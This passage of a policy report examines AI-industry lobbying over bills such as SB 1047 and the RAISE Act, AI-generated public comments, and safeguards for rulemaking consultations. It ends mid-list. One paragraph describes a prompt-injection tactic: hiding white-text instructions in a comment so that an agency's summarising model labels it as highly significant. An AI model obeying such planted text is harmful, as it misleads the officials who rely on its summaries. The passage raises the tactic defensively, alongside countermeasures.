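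The comments also fit badly with the industry's frequent demand for "evidence-based" policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that an industry facing regulation gains from casting doubt on the evidence, because doubt delays action, as tobacco and fossil fuel companies found. A company can benefit from asking for more evidence without supplying any. But some people who ask for more evidence are sincere, and a law based on a mistaken theory of the danger can also do harm.

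Tran and colleagues left out mass comment campaigns but print an example of one, in which two critics of the industry, an animation artist and a small-business owner, sent almost identical letters accusing OpenAI and Google of seeking "special carve outs" in copyright law. The shared wording suggests that a person wrote a template and nobody used AI to vary it.

### California's SB 1047 and its veto

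State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire an independent auditor every year and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as an attack on the power grid. The state attorney general could have sued developers who did not comply.

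OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed Wiener's bill. So did Nancy Pelosi, several other Democrats in Congress, and some academics who feared it would discourage open-source research. Wiener narrowed the bill in August, dropping a proposed new agency and limiting when the attorney general could sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for many of these changes, then wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Musk, who by then owned an AI company, also supported the bill.

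Both chambers passed the bill by large margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, when a small model used in a hospital or power station could be more dangerous than a large one used for chatting. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do.

The veto is probably the clearest case of an AI bill failing after heavy industry opposition. The companies had lost in both chambers and needed only Governor Newsom to agree with them. He also had his own reasons to veto the bill, since AI companies bring California a great deal of tax revenue. The argument about size was serious, and independent critics had made it too. Newsom signed more than a dozen other AI bills that month, so he was not refusing to regulate AI in general.

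### The attempt to stop states from regulating

After SB 1047, AI companies and their allies in Congress tried to prevent such bills altogether. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by one vote, a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. The industry argued that 50 different sets of rules would hold back American companies and help China.

The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to one. State attorneys general and governors from both parties had objected, as had child-safety groups and musicians who wanted to keep state laws against AI imitations of their voices. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had negotiated a five-year compromise with the moratorium's main sponsor and then abandoned it. Senators were less united than the vote suggests, because once the provision was certain to fail, those who liked it had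 little reason to defend it publicly.

The industry lost even though it had the support of the White House and Republican majorities in both chambers. Its opponents had no comparable budget, but their simple objection that Congress was stopping the states from protecting people without offering any protection of its own appealed to both parties.

Supporters tried again that autumn, in the annual defence bill, and failed. In an executive order in December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from them. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* described the order as a challenge to the will of voters in both Democratic and Republican states, and predicted that it would become an issue in the race for Congress. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so states could still pass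 new ones, at the risk of being sued.

### Three state laws

By then Newsom had signed SB 53, a successor to SB 1047. After vetoing the earlier bill, he had appointed a group of experts, who recommended starting with transparency, and Wiener wrote SB 53 along those lines. The law has been in force since January 2026 and requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also bars them from punishing employees who raise safety concerns. The final text did not require audits or a way to shut models down. Anthropic endorsed the bill, but several trade associations still opposed it.

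New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on changes before signing it. Transformer, which covers AI policy, summed up the episode as "Hochul guts the RAISE Act". The maximum fine for a first violation fell to $1 million, and most of what remained resembled SB 53. But New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, much shorter than SB 53's, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by The Paypers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

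Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Wiener's SB 1047 had contained the same requirement. The industry's victory in California therefore delayed audits by about two years from the date in that bill, and the first state to adopt them had fewer AI companies to lose.

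The governors of California and New York each removed the provisions that would have cost companies the most and left requirements to publish and report. This fits the weak form of the vulnerability argument, in which rules arrive late and do less. Requirements to publish still help a government that knows less than the companies do, because they give officials information they would otherwise have to get from lobbyists.

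### Export controls and a voluntary accord

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what technology foreigners may receive, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the government now has a licensing system in practice.

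This is strong evidence against the claim that governments can no longer control AI companies. Officials took a leading developer's best products off the market when AI was already good at persuasion and AI companies were spending heavily on politics. They did not need a new law, so there was no committee vote to influence. Congress had given the department this power years earlier and had exempted export controls from notice and comment, so there was also no public comment period to flood.

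The episode is weaker evidence that governments can regulate AI well. The department acted against one company for 19 days, which is much easier than supervising a whole industry for years. Anthropic could comply because its models run on computers it controls, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. An agency that can act without explaining itself can also act for bad reasons, or give way to a phone call the public never hears about. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that the administration was still withholding information about the framework by early November.

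On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed voluntary commitments with the president, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (As Arnold & Porter explain in *What's In A Name?*, the administration now calls all AI "super intelligence".) Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

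Seven companies made voluntary promises to the Biden White House in July 2023. Some of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed thought such promises could set the agenda for later regulation in the companies' favour. The accord may do the same if Congress copies it into law and adds nothing. But it could also make a strict law easier to pass, because companies that already pay auditors can hardly claim that audits are impossible.

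### Money on both sides of the 2026 elections

In August 2025, the month after the Senate rejected the moratorium, the industry's supporters launched the super PAC Leading the Future. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. It started with about $100 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors.

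Two former members of Congress, one from each party, set up a rival network called Public First, which supports stronger safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company barred its gifts from paying for election campaigns, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million. Money from AI companies and their leaders therefore paid for both sides of the debate, which the vulnerability argument does not account for. Anthropic could also benefit from rules that its competitors find harder to follow, so its support for a rule does not prove that the rule is in the public interest.

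The two networks spent $50.7 million on primary elections, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent at least $13 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future removed an opponent but did not gain an ally.

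Both networks then became more cautious. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Rick Claypool of the consumer group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout".

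Its largest spending on a competitive November race was in South Carolina, where it spent between $4 million and $5 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. On the same day voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Stan put AI super PACs' total spending at $79 million across 68 seats. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

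The super PACs can still claim high success rates because they back many candidates who are certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which Leading the Future modelled itself. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92%. Its candidates had won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

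Supporters of regulation did less well than some of them believed. Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the safety groups "won big", but the race-by-race results in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) are more mixed. Public First spent $600,000 against a Republican congressman in Colorado, who lost, but it had also spent $960,000 in an Alabama primary on a Republican who lost in November. Most Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost, because it was a very good year for Democrats. The results are therefore weak evidence of which network's message voters preferred.

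Analysts disagree about how much AI mattered to voters. *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech*, published by The Information, attributes the Democrats' success partly to voters' anxiety about AI, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks opposition to data centres shaped several important races. Hashim doubts that AI decided many votes outside local contests and ballot measures. The ballot measures are the best evidence because people voted directly on data centres. But someone who votes against a data centre because of noise and higher electricity bills may have no opinion about safety tests for frontier models.

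Election results can also miss this money's main effect, because a super PAC does not have to win many races if legislators fear that it will attack them next. White argues that much of the cryptocurrency industry's power in Congress came from this fear, and that the industry's losses have weakened it. The same is probably true of Leading the Future, though it ended the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank and donors who can easily give more.

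### What the new Congress can do

*What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Democrats won both the House and the Senate, and that Republicans lost at least seven Senate seats. Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong law on frontier AI early in 2027, perhaps one that requires testing and government approval of the most powerful models.

*How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) points out that President Trump can veto any such bill. On the day after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. They would then need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, but 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto. Whether a bill becomes law therefore depends largely on whether the president signs it, and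 a company that wants to stop it can concentrate on one person, as the opponents of SB 1047 did.

Haven (2026), in *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can't Repeat Congress's Tech Governance Failures*, warns that the companies will also court the Democrats. Haven says both parties have long given in to the technology industry's money and access, and to its arguments that regulation would damage the economy and national security. Haven runs Data & Society, a research institute that wants stricter rules, but the earlier record in Congress supports Haven's warning.

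### How much of the record AI-enabled influence explains

Anyone who knew the history of privacy law could have predicted most of what has happened with AI regulation. The FTC asked Congress for an online privacy law in 2000. The EU adopted its general data protection law in 2016 and California passed its own privacy law in 2018, but Congress had still not passed a comprehensive one when the AI Act took effect in 2024. AI regulation has followed almost the same order, with the EU first, then California and other states, and Congress last. The technology companies that resisted a federal privacy law used ordinary lobbyists, mostly before language models could write a convincing letter.

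The timing also counts against a large role for AI-enabled influence, because AI rules became easier to pass in the US as models became more persuasive. SB 1047 failed in 2024, but three states adopted laws on frontier AI between September 2025 and July 2026, when models were far better. The EU moved in the other direction over roughly the same period, but its governments had begun to worry about competing with the US and China, and the companies that asked for a pause did so in a signed letter.

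Rivalry with China has probably been the most effective argument against federal regulation. It gives officials a patriotic reason to oppose a rule, and it is hard to disprove. Companies encourage the argument, but many officials sincerely believe it and would even without lobbying. The rivalry does not make regulation impossible, since China itself adopted binding rules for generative AI in 2023. Ideology also matters, because many Republicans distrust regulation of business in general. Yet many of them also defend the right of states to make their own laws, which helps explain why the moratorium failed.

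Known cases of AI-enabled influence over AI policy are few and small. The Acutus website is the best documented case, and there is no sign that it changed a bill. Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to Leading the Future, paid TikTok influencers to promote its message. The Midas Project also connected the nonprofit to fake social media accounts, one of which posed as an extreme critic of AI. Paid promotion and fake accounts are old tactics that don't require AI.

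The visible record probably understates how much AI contributes to this lobbying. Lobbyists on both sides now use chatbots to search bills, draft amendments and prepare arguments, which counts as AI-enabled influence even though nobody reports it. Any effect would look the same as slightly better ordinary lobbying. It probably did not change the outcomes here, because most of them depended on decisions by a few well-known officials who already had plenty of advice: Newsom's veto, Blackburn's change of mind, Hochul's amendments and the Commission's new timetable.

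The companies weakened or delayed several important rules, which is a real reason to worry about their political power. But the record contains very little evidence that AI was the source of that power. Restricting AI-written letters would not have saved SB 1047 or kept the EU's standards on schedule.

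## Protecting consultation and lobbying from AI-driven influence

Even if AI-written letters have not decided the outcome of any AI bill, officials need to know who is writing to them. Most of the protections that governments have tried or proposed apply to public comments, where forged names and huge volumes have already caused problems, and fewer apply to private lobbying.

US agencies were slow to react to the first large wave of fake comments. In 2019, two years after the net neutrality forgeries, a Senate subcommittee staff report, *Abuses of the Federal Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Process*, found that agencies lacked processes and policies for identifying and handling mass, computer-generated and falsely signed comments, according to *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments*.

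Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, counted the rulemaking comments published on Regulations.gov, the website that more than 200 US agencies use. The average rose from about 279,000 a year in 2008–2015 to 1.52 million a year in 2016–2025. Most of those later years came before ChatGPT, so AI is unlikely to explain the whole rise. A small number of proposals attract most of the comments, and it is still rare for a proposal to receive 100,000 or more.

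### What the Administrative Conference recommended in 2021

ACUS, the advisory body on agency procedure, adopted its non-binding recommendations in June 2021. ACUS's *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021) contains the full text, with different advice for three kinds of comment, though a comment can be of more than one kind.

| Kind of comment | Definition | Main advice to agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | Comments that arrive in large volumes, including organised copies | Use software to group copies, and accept one comment with many signatures |
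| Computer-generated | Software, not a person, produced the substance | Flag these comments or store them separately, and check that a human is submitting |
| Falsely attributed | The named person did not submit it | Let people have their names removed, even after the deadline |

An agency may rely on a comment even if it knows the writer used a false name, as long as it posts an anonymised version and mentions this in the final rule. A good argument about boiler safety is equally good whoever wrote it. The name matters more when the writer claims first-hand knowledge, such as twenty years of repairing boilers.

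ACUS wrote this advice before ChatGPT was released and is now returning to the subject. In April 2026 it advertised for a consultant to study how agencies process comments, according to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026). In October it asked the public for views.

### Checking who sent a comment

The simplest check is a CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Regulations.gov had this kind of check by 2021. A CAPTCHA can stop a crude program like the one Weiss used in Idaho, but Schmitz and colleagues note that CAPTCHAs no longer reliably tell people from machines. Agencies that run their own comment systems, such as the FCC, need their own checks.

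A stronger check is to email the named sender and count the comment only once that person confirms it. This would catch a company that signs real people's names without asking them, unless the company also supplies email addresses it controls. People are more likely to respond if the request arrives a minute after they submit a comment. When the Southern California air agency contacted 172 people after the event, only two confirmed that they had sent a message. Discarding every unconfirmed email would have thrown out the other 170, probably including many genuine ones.

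A government digital identity, which ties each submission to one person, is the strongest option. Schmitz and colleagues recommend adding it to the services most exposed to flooding, because software can then enforce a limit per person. More than 100 jurisdictions have some form of digital identity, and it is mandatory in Estonia, Denmark, Singapore and South Korea. Nobody has yet measured how much it reduces flooding.

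All these checks work against false names and automated submissions. They do little about persuasion, or about a 500-page brief that a company signs with its own name. They also miss false statements in letters that real people approve, as in the Paramount campaign. The checks put some people off too, such as a chemical plant worker who may not want to log in with a government identity to describe the plant's leaks.

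### Grouping and counting comments

Grouping saves time because staff can read one copy of a form letter and answer it once. If a language model has reworded each letter, the agency needs software that groups letters by meaning, which is more error-prone than matching identical text. Suppose 3,000 letters object to the cost of a rule and one of them adds that the cost would close a rural hospital. Software that files all 3,000 under "cost" would hide the point about the hospital.

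An accurate count of comments also matters, because journalists and politicians use the total as a measure of public feeling even though it has almost no legal weight. Until September 2026, anyone could inflate the total on Regulations.gov without AI or forged letters. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) explains that the form asked people who attached a file how many people or organisations they represented, and the website added whatever number they typed, up to 999,999, to the public total. When Marcum and Haddad tested this on a proposal with 310 comments, the count passed a million by the next day.

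A proposal about federal grants received about 164,000 comments, not the 500,000 that reporters had cited. The General Services Administration, which runs the website, removed the question from the form on 4 September.

### The Comment Integrity and Management Act

Congress has considered turning some of this advice into law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), or H.R. 9643, defines a computer-generated comment as one "the substance of which is primarily generated by computer software", including AI. A mass comment is part of an organised submission of many "identical, or substantively identical" comments from different people or organisations. Agencies would have to:

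- verify "to the greatest extent possible", at the time of submission, that a human being submitted each electronic comment;
- decide, where practicable, whether it is a mass comment, and label it if so;
- adopt a policy within a year on how they post and consider both mass and computer-generated comments.

The White House budget office would issue guidance within 240 days. GAO would have two years to report on how common computer-generated comments are and how agencies could identify them.

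The bill has large gaps. It requires a label for mass comments but not for computer-generated ones. A person who pastes in a letter from ChatGPT would pass the check that the sender is human. An employee of a marketing company who submits forged letters by hand would also pass, because the bill doesn't require agencies to confirm the sender's name. A campaign could also try to avoid the mass comment label by having AI write a different argument for each supporter.

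As introduced, the bill let agencies post one sample of a mass comment along with the number of copies. Vote Smart's *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024* records that a supporter of an earlier version told the House that agencies sometimes get the same paragraph 3,000 times. But posting only a sample makes it harder for people to check that their own comment arrived. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026), which the committee's chairman, James Comer, offered in July, left this option out. The bill's sponsor, Clay Higgins, said in the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026) that changes to the bill had addressed Democrats' concerns.

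They were evidently not enough. The committee approved an amended bill on 22 July by 24 votes to 19, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026), and Legis1 reports that only Republicans voted for it and only Democrats voted against it. The 2024 version passed the House but never got a vote in the Senate, according to The Lobby's *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024* (2024). The current bill will lapse in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats will control the committee from then.

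### Why AI detectors flag real people

Labelling computer-generated comments is difficult because software can't recognise them perfectly. If an agency received 20,000 comments, all written by real people in their own words, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 200 of them.

The share of flags that are wrong depends on how many fakes there are. Assume that the detector catches 90% of fakes.

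| Fakes among 20,000 comments | Fakes flagged | Genuine comments flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200 | 100% |
| 200 | 180 | 198 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 190 | 17% |

The table assumes that no genuine commenter used AI, which is no longer realistic. Suppose that there are 1,000 fakes and that a tenth of the 19,000 genuine commenters had a chatbot write up their views. The detector would flag about 1,710 of those 1,900 comments, as well as 171 that people wrote themselves. About two-thirds of all flagged comments would then come from real people expressing their own opinions. A more accurate detector would not help, because AI did write most of the flagged comments from real people.

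AI detectors may also misjudge some groups of writers more often than others. Liang and colleagues found in 2023 that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of a set of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. Newer detectors are better, but an agency should test for this bias before relying on one. In *Defending against AI Lobbyists*, Schneier and Sanders object to detection, arguing that if a message expresses what a real person thinks, it shouldn't matter whether AI, a translation tool or a human assistant helped write it. Skerry also opposes any ban on using AI to write or edit one's own comment.

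The harm from wrongly flagging a comment depends on what the agency does next. If it emails the 190 people in the last row of the table and asks them to confirm their comments, each loses a minute or two. If it deletes the comments, those people are shut out of the consultation, and the agency may discard a significant objection that it was legally required to answer.

### Fees and limits

Governments have long dealt with surges in demand by making it harder to apply. Schmitz and colleagues conclude from this history that fees, limits and similar measures would probably stop most flooding. Governments had already responded to AI in 56% of the cases in their dataset, mostly with small steps. They made access harder in 14 cases, redesigned part of the service in 13 and introduced AI tools of their own in 21.

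These figures show which measures governments tried, but Schmitz and colleagues did not measure whether those measures worked. At least one of them, blocking internet addresses, is easy to get around. Japanese authorities blocked some addresses from submitting comments, but when a website blocked Weiss's program in Idaho, the program continued through addresses in other cities.

The main drawback is unequal access. Fees and in-person appointments are among the fastest measures to introduce, but they deter poor people and those who are less comfortable with technology more than anyone else. Even small changes in effort can have large effects. When Boston introduced an app for reporting problems such as potholes, reports rose by 33%. The extra reports presumably described real problems, and a government that made reporting harder again would lose many of them.

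A fee can work well against mass forgery. At $5 a comment, the broadband industry's 8.5 million fake comments on net neutrality would have cost an extra $42.5 million, ten times the campaign's budget. But a pensioner sending a paragraph would pay the same $5 as a company sending a 4,000-page brief that takes staff weeks to answer. Charging for the right to comment may also be unlawful, and Schmitz and colleagues advise governments to find out which measures are legal before they need them.

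Length limits deal better with complexity, but they could also keep out detailed evidence that agencies need. As a compromise, agencies could require a two-page summary that lists each objection and where to find its evidence. Staff could then see at once that a brief makes 20 points, although they would still have to answer the significant ones.

Measures can target the organisers instead of the public. In the Netherlands, where objections to property valuations had surged, a reform stopped intermediary companies from collecting fees on certain requests. Homeowners could still object, but companies had less reason to file objections in bulk.

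### More staff, or AI to read submissions

Hiring more staff restricts nobody's access, but it is expensive and training takes time. A few proposals attract most of the comments, so agencies would do better to share a team that moves to wherever a surge occurs than to each employ enough people for their busiest month. The shared team could log and sort comments, but each agency's own specialists would still have to answer technical points.

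AI is cheaper and faster, which is probably why it was the most common of the three responses that Schmitz and colleagues counted. The AI was usually a narrow tool, such as one that measures sentiment in planning comments. The researchers expect that fuller use of AI agents could let an office process many more cases, but there is little precedent for it, and many countries' laws restrict automated decisions.

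Skerry cites critics who fear that if AI reads public comments and drafts the replies, agencies will engage with the public only superficially. A legal group, Student Defense, has sued the Department of Education to find out how it used AI in rulemaking, including whether AI reviewed comments and wrote responses. Skerry recommends that agencies disclose which AI they used and how, and that people verify the results.

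When agencies use AI to read comments, they also create a new way to cheat. A commenter could hide an instruction in a document, perhaps in white text on a white page, telling the agency's model to describe the comment as highly significant. Staff who read only the model's summary would not see the instruction. Agencies can strip out hidden text and test their tools with planted examples, but a long brief could also influence a model in less obvious ways, such as by repeating its main claim in every section.

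For most agencies, the best arrangement is probably to let AI group and search comments while people read at least one full comment from each group and everything from organisations with relevant evidence. Staff would still have a lot to read, but much less than 20,000 letters.

### Disclosing who pays

In several of the investigated campaigns, the hardest thing to find out was who had paid. US federal law requires lobbyists to register and to report their clients, subjects and spending every quarter, but it mainly covers direct contact with officials. It exempts comments filed in response to a Federal Register notice, and it does not require a group to report what it spends on urging the public to write in. Washington State requires sponsors of larger campaigns of this kind to register, so a wider law is possible.

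A law could also require groups to disclose their use of AI. Stating only that they used AI would soon be useless, since nearly every lobbyist now does. A more informative disclosure would say whether software wrote the first draft of each letter, which company supplied the software, what instructions the company gave it and how many letters people sent unchanged. The instructions would be especially useful in the Paramount case, because they would show whether someone had told the software to turn every letter against the lawsuit.

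| Campaign | Check for a human sender | Confirmation by the named sender | Disclosure of the funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry's net neutrality comments | Little help | Would have exposed many forgeries | Would have shown the industry's role |
| Southern California emails | Little help | Would have exposed any forgeries | Would have shown who paid |
| Paramount letters | No help | No help, because senders approved the letters | Would have shown who paid |
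| Acutus news site | No help | No help | Would have shown who paid, if the law covered such sites |

Disclosure would have added something in all four cases, while the identity checks would have helped in two. The weakness of disclosure is that money can pass through several organisations before it reaches the campaign, so a useful law would have to require the name of the original source, as Schneier and Sanders recommend. It should also have a spending threshold high enough to spare small groups the paperwork, such as a residents' association that spends $300 on leaflets.

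Knowing who funded a letter campaign helps an official judge the letters, though it doesn't show whether they are true. A board member who knew that a gas company had paid for 20,000 emails might still vote against a heater rule, but would be less likely to mistake the emails for spontaneous public opposition.

### Fraud and impersonation law

Anyone who signs a stranger's name to a comment could be prosecuted under state or federal law, according to ACUS. Few penalties have followed. In the net neutrality case, the lead generators paid, but the broadband companies that benefited did not.

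Schneier and Sanders want to close that gap with higher penalties for organisations that benefit from AI-assisted impersonation, and a stronger duty to avoid using it "unknowingly". A client would then have reason to check that its contractor's signatures were real before submitting them. The duty would need limits, since a charity should not be penalised for a forgery by a volunteer it had never heard of.

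Two California laws come close to addressing the problem. One makes it a crime to impersonate a real person online without consent in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. A prosecutor would have to prove that purpose, and the law does not cover invented people. The other, in force since 2019, bans using a bot to pose as a human in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. A regulator's vote is not an election, so this law would not cover a bot that lobbied the Southern California air board.

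Ohio officials have received comments against renewable energy in the names of people who had not authorised them or do not seem to exist. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) reports that regulators "have done little to crack down on the problem". Catherine Turcer of Common Cause Ohio, which campaigns for open government, warned that the fake comments would continue if nobody addressed them.

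Legal action is also slow, as the late settlement over the net neutrality comments showed. Penalties might deter future campaigns, but an agency needs a way to deal with suspicious comments before it makes its decision.

### Free speech, petition and anonymity

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects both speech and the right to petition the government, and the Supreme Court has applied it even to deceptive campaigns. In the 1950s a group of railroads hired a publicity firm to turn the public and officials against truck companies, using material that appeared to come from independent groups. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr* (1961), the Court held that federal competition law did not forbid this. The decision shows that courts are reluctant to punish an attempt to influence government simply because it is misleading, though it does not protect every forged letter.

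The Court also protects anonymity. Ohio fined Margaret McIntyre for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax, and in 1995 the Court struck down the state's ban on anonymous campaign literature. A law requiring every commenter to prove their identity would probably face a similar challenge, but the outcome is hard to predict because a comment to an agency differs from a leaflet. An agency could reduce the risk by checking identities privately and letting people publish their comments without a name. Cryptographic credentials could go further by proving that someone is a real person who has not already commented, without revealing who they are, though people could still lend or sell their credentials.

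Governments have much more freedom to decide how to treat what they receive. In 1984 the Court held that the Constitution does not give people a right to make officials listen. The duty to consider comments on rules comes mainly from a statute, the Administrative Procedure Act. The Court has also upheld disclosure requirements for paid lobbyists since 1954. Grouping copies of the same comment and naming funders are therefore easier to defend in court than banning AI-written comments or turning away people who will not identify themselves.

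### What the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act has no rule specifically on lobbying, but two of its articles cover related conduct. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. This ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5 also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a harmful way. Both bans have applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

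Ordinary lobbying would almost never meet this test. An accurate AI-written brief is not deceptive, and even a misleading one may not impair the judgement of an official who has advisers and hears from the other side. A chatbot that posed as a constituent and gave an official invented evidence would come closer to meeting it. A regulator would still have to show that the official decided differently because of the chatbot and that significant harm was likely. Nobody has shown this even for the 20,000 emails in California.

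Article 50 requires companies that provide chatbots to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect, except when a tool only helps with standard editing. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, though the Commission had proposed extra time for marking the output of systems already on sale.

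An AI-drafted letter to a member of the European Parliament would normally fall outside the disclosure duty, because the sender is not publishing it to inform the public. The duty would cover a website like Acutus, but it exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. If the operator of a European site checked articles as hastily as Acutus's operator did, a court might have to decide whether that counts as a review. Machine-readable marks are also easy to remove from text by retyping or rewording it.

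The Act treats AI systems intended to influence elections, referendums or how people vote as high-risk, but this category does not cover systems intended to influence officials. A separate EU regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, comes closer to covering lobbying. It requires paid messages designed to influence "a legislative or regulatory process" to carry a label and name the sponsor. The regulation could cover a paid advert telling people to oppose a heater rule, but it would not cover a private meeting with a commissioner's staff.

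### Developers' own limits

AI companies can stop some of this before a message reaches anyone. They can train a model to refuse requests to impersonate constituents, and they can look for customers who generate thousands of similar letters and close their accounts. GPT-5.2's refusals in the conspiracy experiments suggest that training can be effective.

AI companies disagree about how much political use to forbid. OpenAI bans political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic also had a broad ban until September 2025, when it narrowed the ban to uses that are deceptive or disruptive to democratic processes, or that involve targeting voters. The narrower rule is easier to defend because a strict ban on lobbying would stop a tenants' group from using Claude to write to its city council, while a large company could still pay a law firm to write the same letter.

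An AI developer's usage policy does not limit the developer's own lobbying. It also gives the developer power over its critics, since the same staff who close an account used to forge consultation responses could close the account of a group campaigning for stricter AI laws. Developers could reduce that risk by publishing how many accounts they close and why, and by letting customers appeal to someone outside the company.

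Developers' limits also do not cover models that people run on their own computers. Anyone determined to forge letters can use such a model, so the limits are most useful against careless or casual users.

### Whether these protections leave the powerful as powerful

Schneier and Sanders object to much of this approach. They say governments tend to respond to a fast threat by slowing things down, for example through more identity checks, aggressive detection of AI messages and longer legislative or regulatory procedures. They think these measures may have some value, but "they do nothing to make the already powerful actors less powerful", which they call the trap of "privileging the status quo".

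Adding an identity check to an agency's comment form does not hurt a company that already meets officials regularly, and it may help the company by discouraging some of its opponents from commenting. A longer procedure also favours whoever prefers the current rules, and in AI policy that is often the companies.

The objection goes too far in one respect, because forging 8.5 million comments takes money, and a check that makes forgery harder limits one way of buying influence. But money can still pay for others, including lobbyists, research and campaign donations.

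Schmitz and colleagues are more optimistic than Schneier and Sanders, mainly because they ask whether public offices can keep working, and fees would probably achieve that. Schneier and Sanders ask whose interests the rules serve. An agency could clear its backlog and still write every rule to suit the largest companies.

As an alternative, they propose limits on campaign contributions and disclosure of lobbying, but they consider it more important to make it easier for people to take part. They suggest childcare at public hearings, more direct contact between representatives and constituents, and paid leave to vote, testify or attend a town meeting. A nurse who explains a staffing rule to a legislator in person is difficult to fake, and the legislator can ask her questions.

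Nobody has tested whether these measures would offset AI-assisted lobbying, and paid leave would itself need a law that employers might oppose. The measures would also bring in more submissions, so they would work only if agencies had the capacity to read them. Still, if Fan and Yao are right that much of the inequality in rulemaking arises before an agency reads any submissions, there is some reason to expect the measures to help.

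Agencies can address that without waiting for Congress. ACUS recommended in 2021 that agencies publish videos or simple guides explaining which kinds of comment are most useful. An agency could also write to the people a proposal would affect, tell them which clause to read and ask a specific question, such as how much it would cost to install a new heater in their home.

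## Regulatory designs that depend less on persuading officials

Identity checks and disclosure rules help officials judge what people tell them. A government can also choose forms of regulation that would still work if lobbyists won over some officials despite these measures. These designs move important decisions to an earlier date or to different people, but lobbyists can then lobby earlier or lobby those people instead.

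### Preparing before restraint is needed

Barnett wants governments to build the means of restraining AI development now and decide later whether to use them. A government that waited for an emergency would have to find the chips, design inspections and negotiate with rivals just when AI companies were lobbying hardest. The main proposals are:

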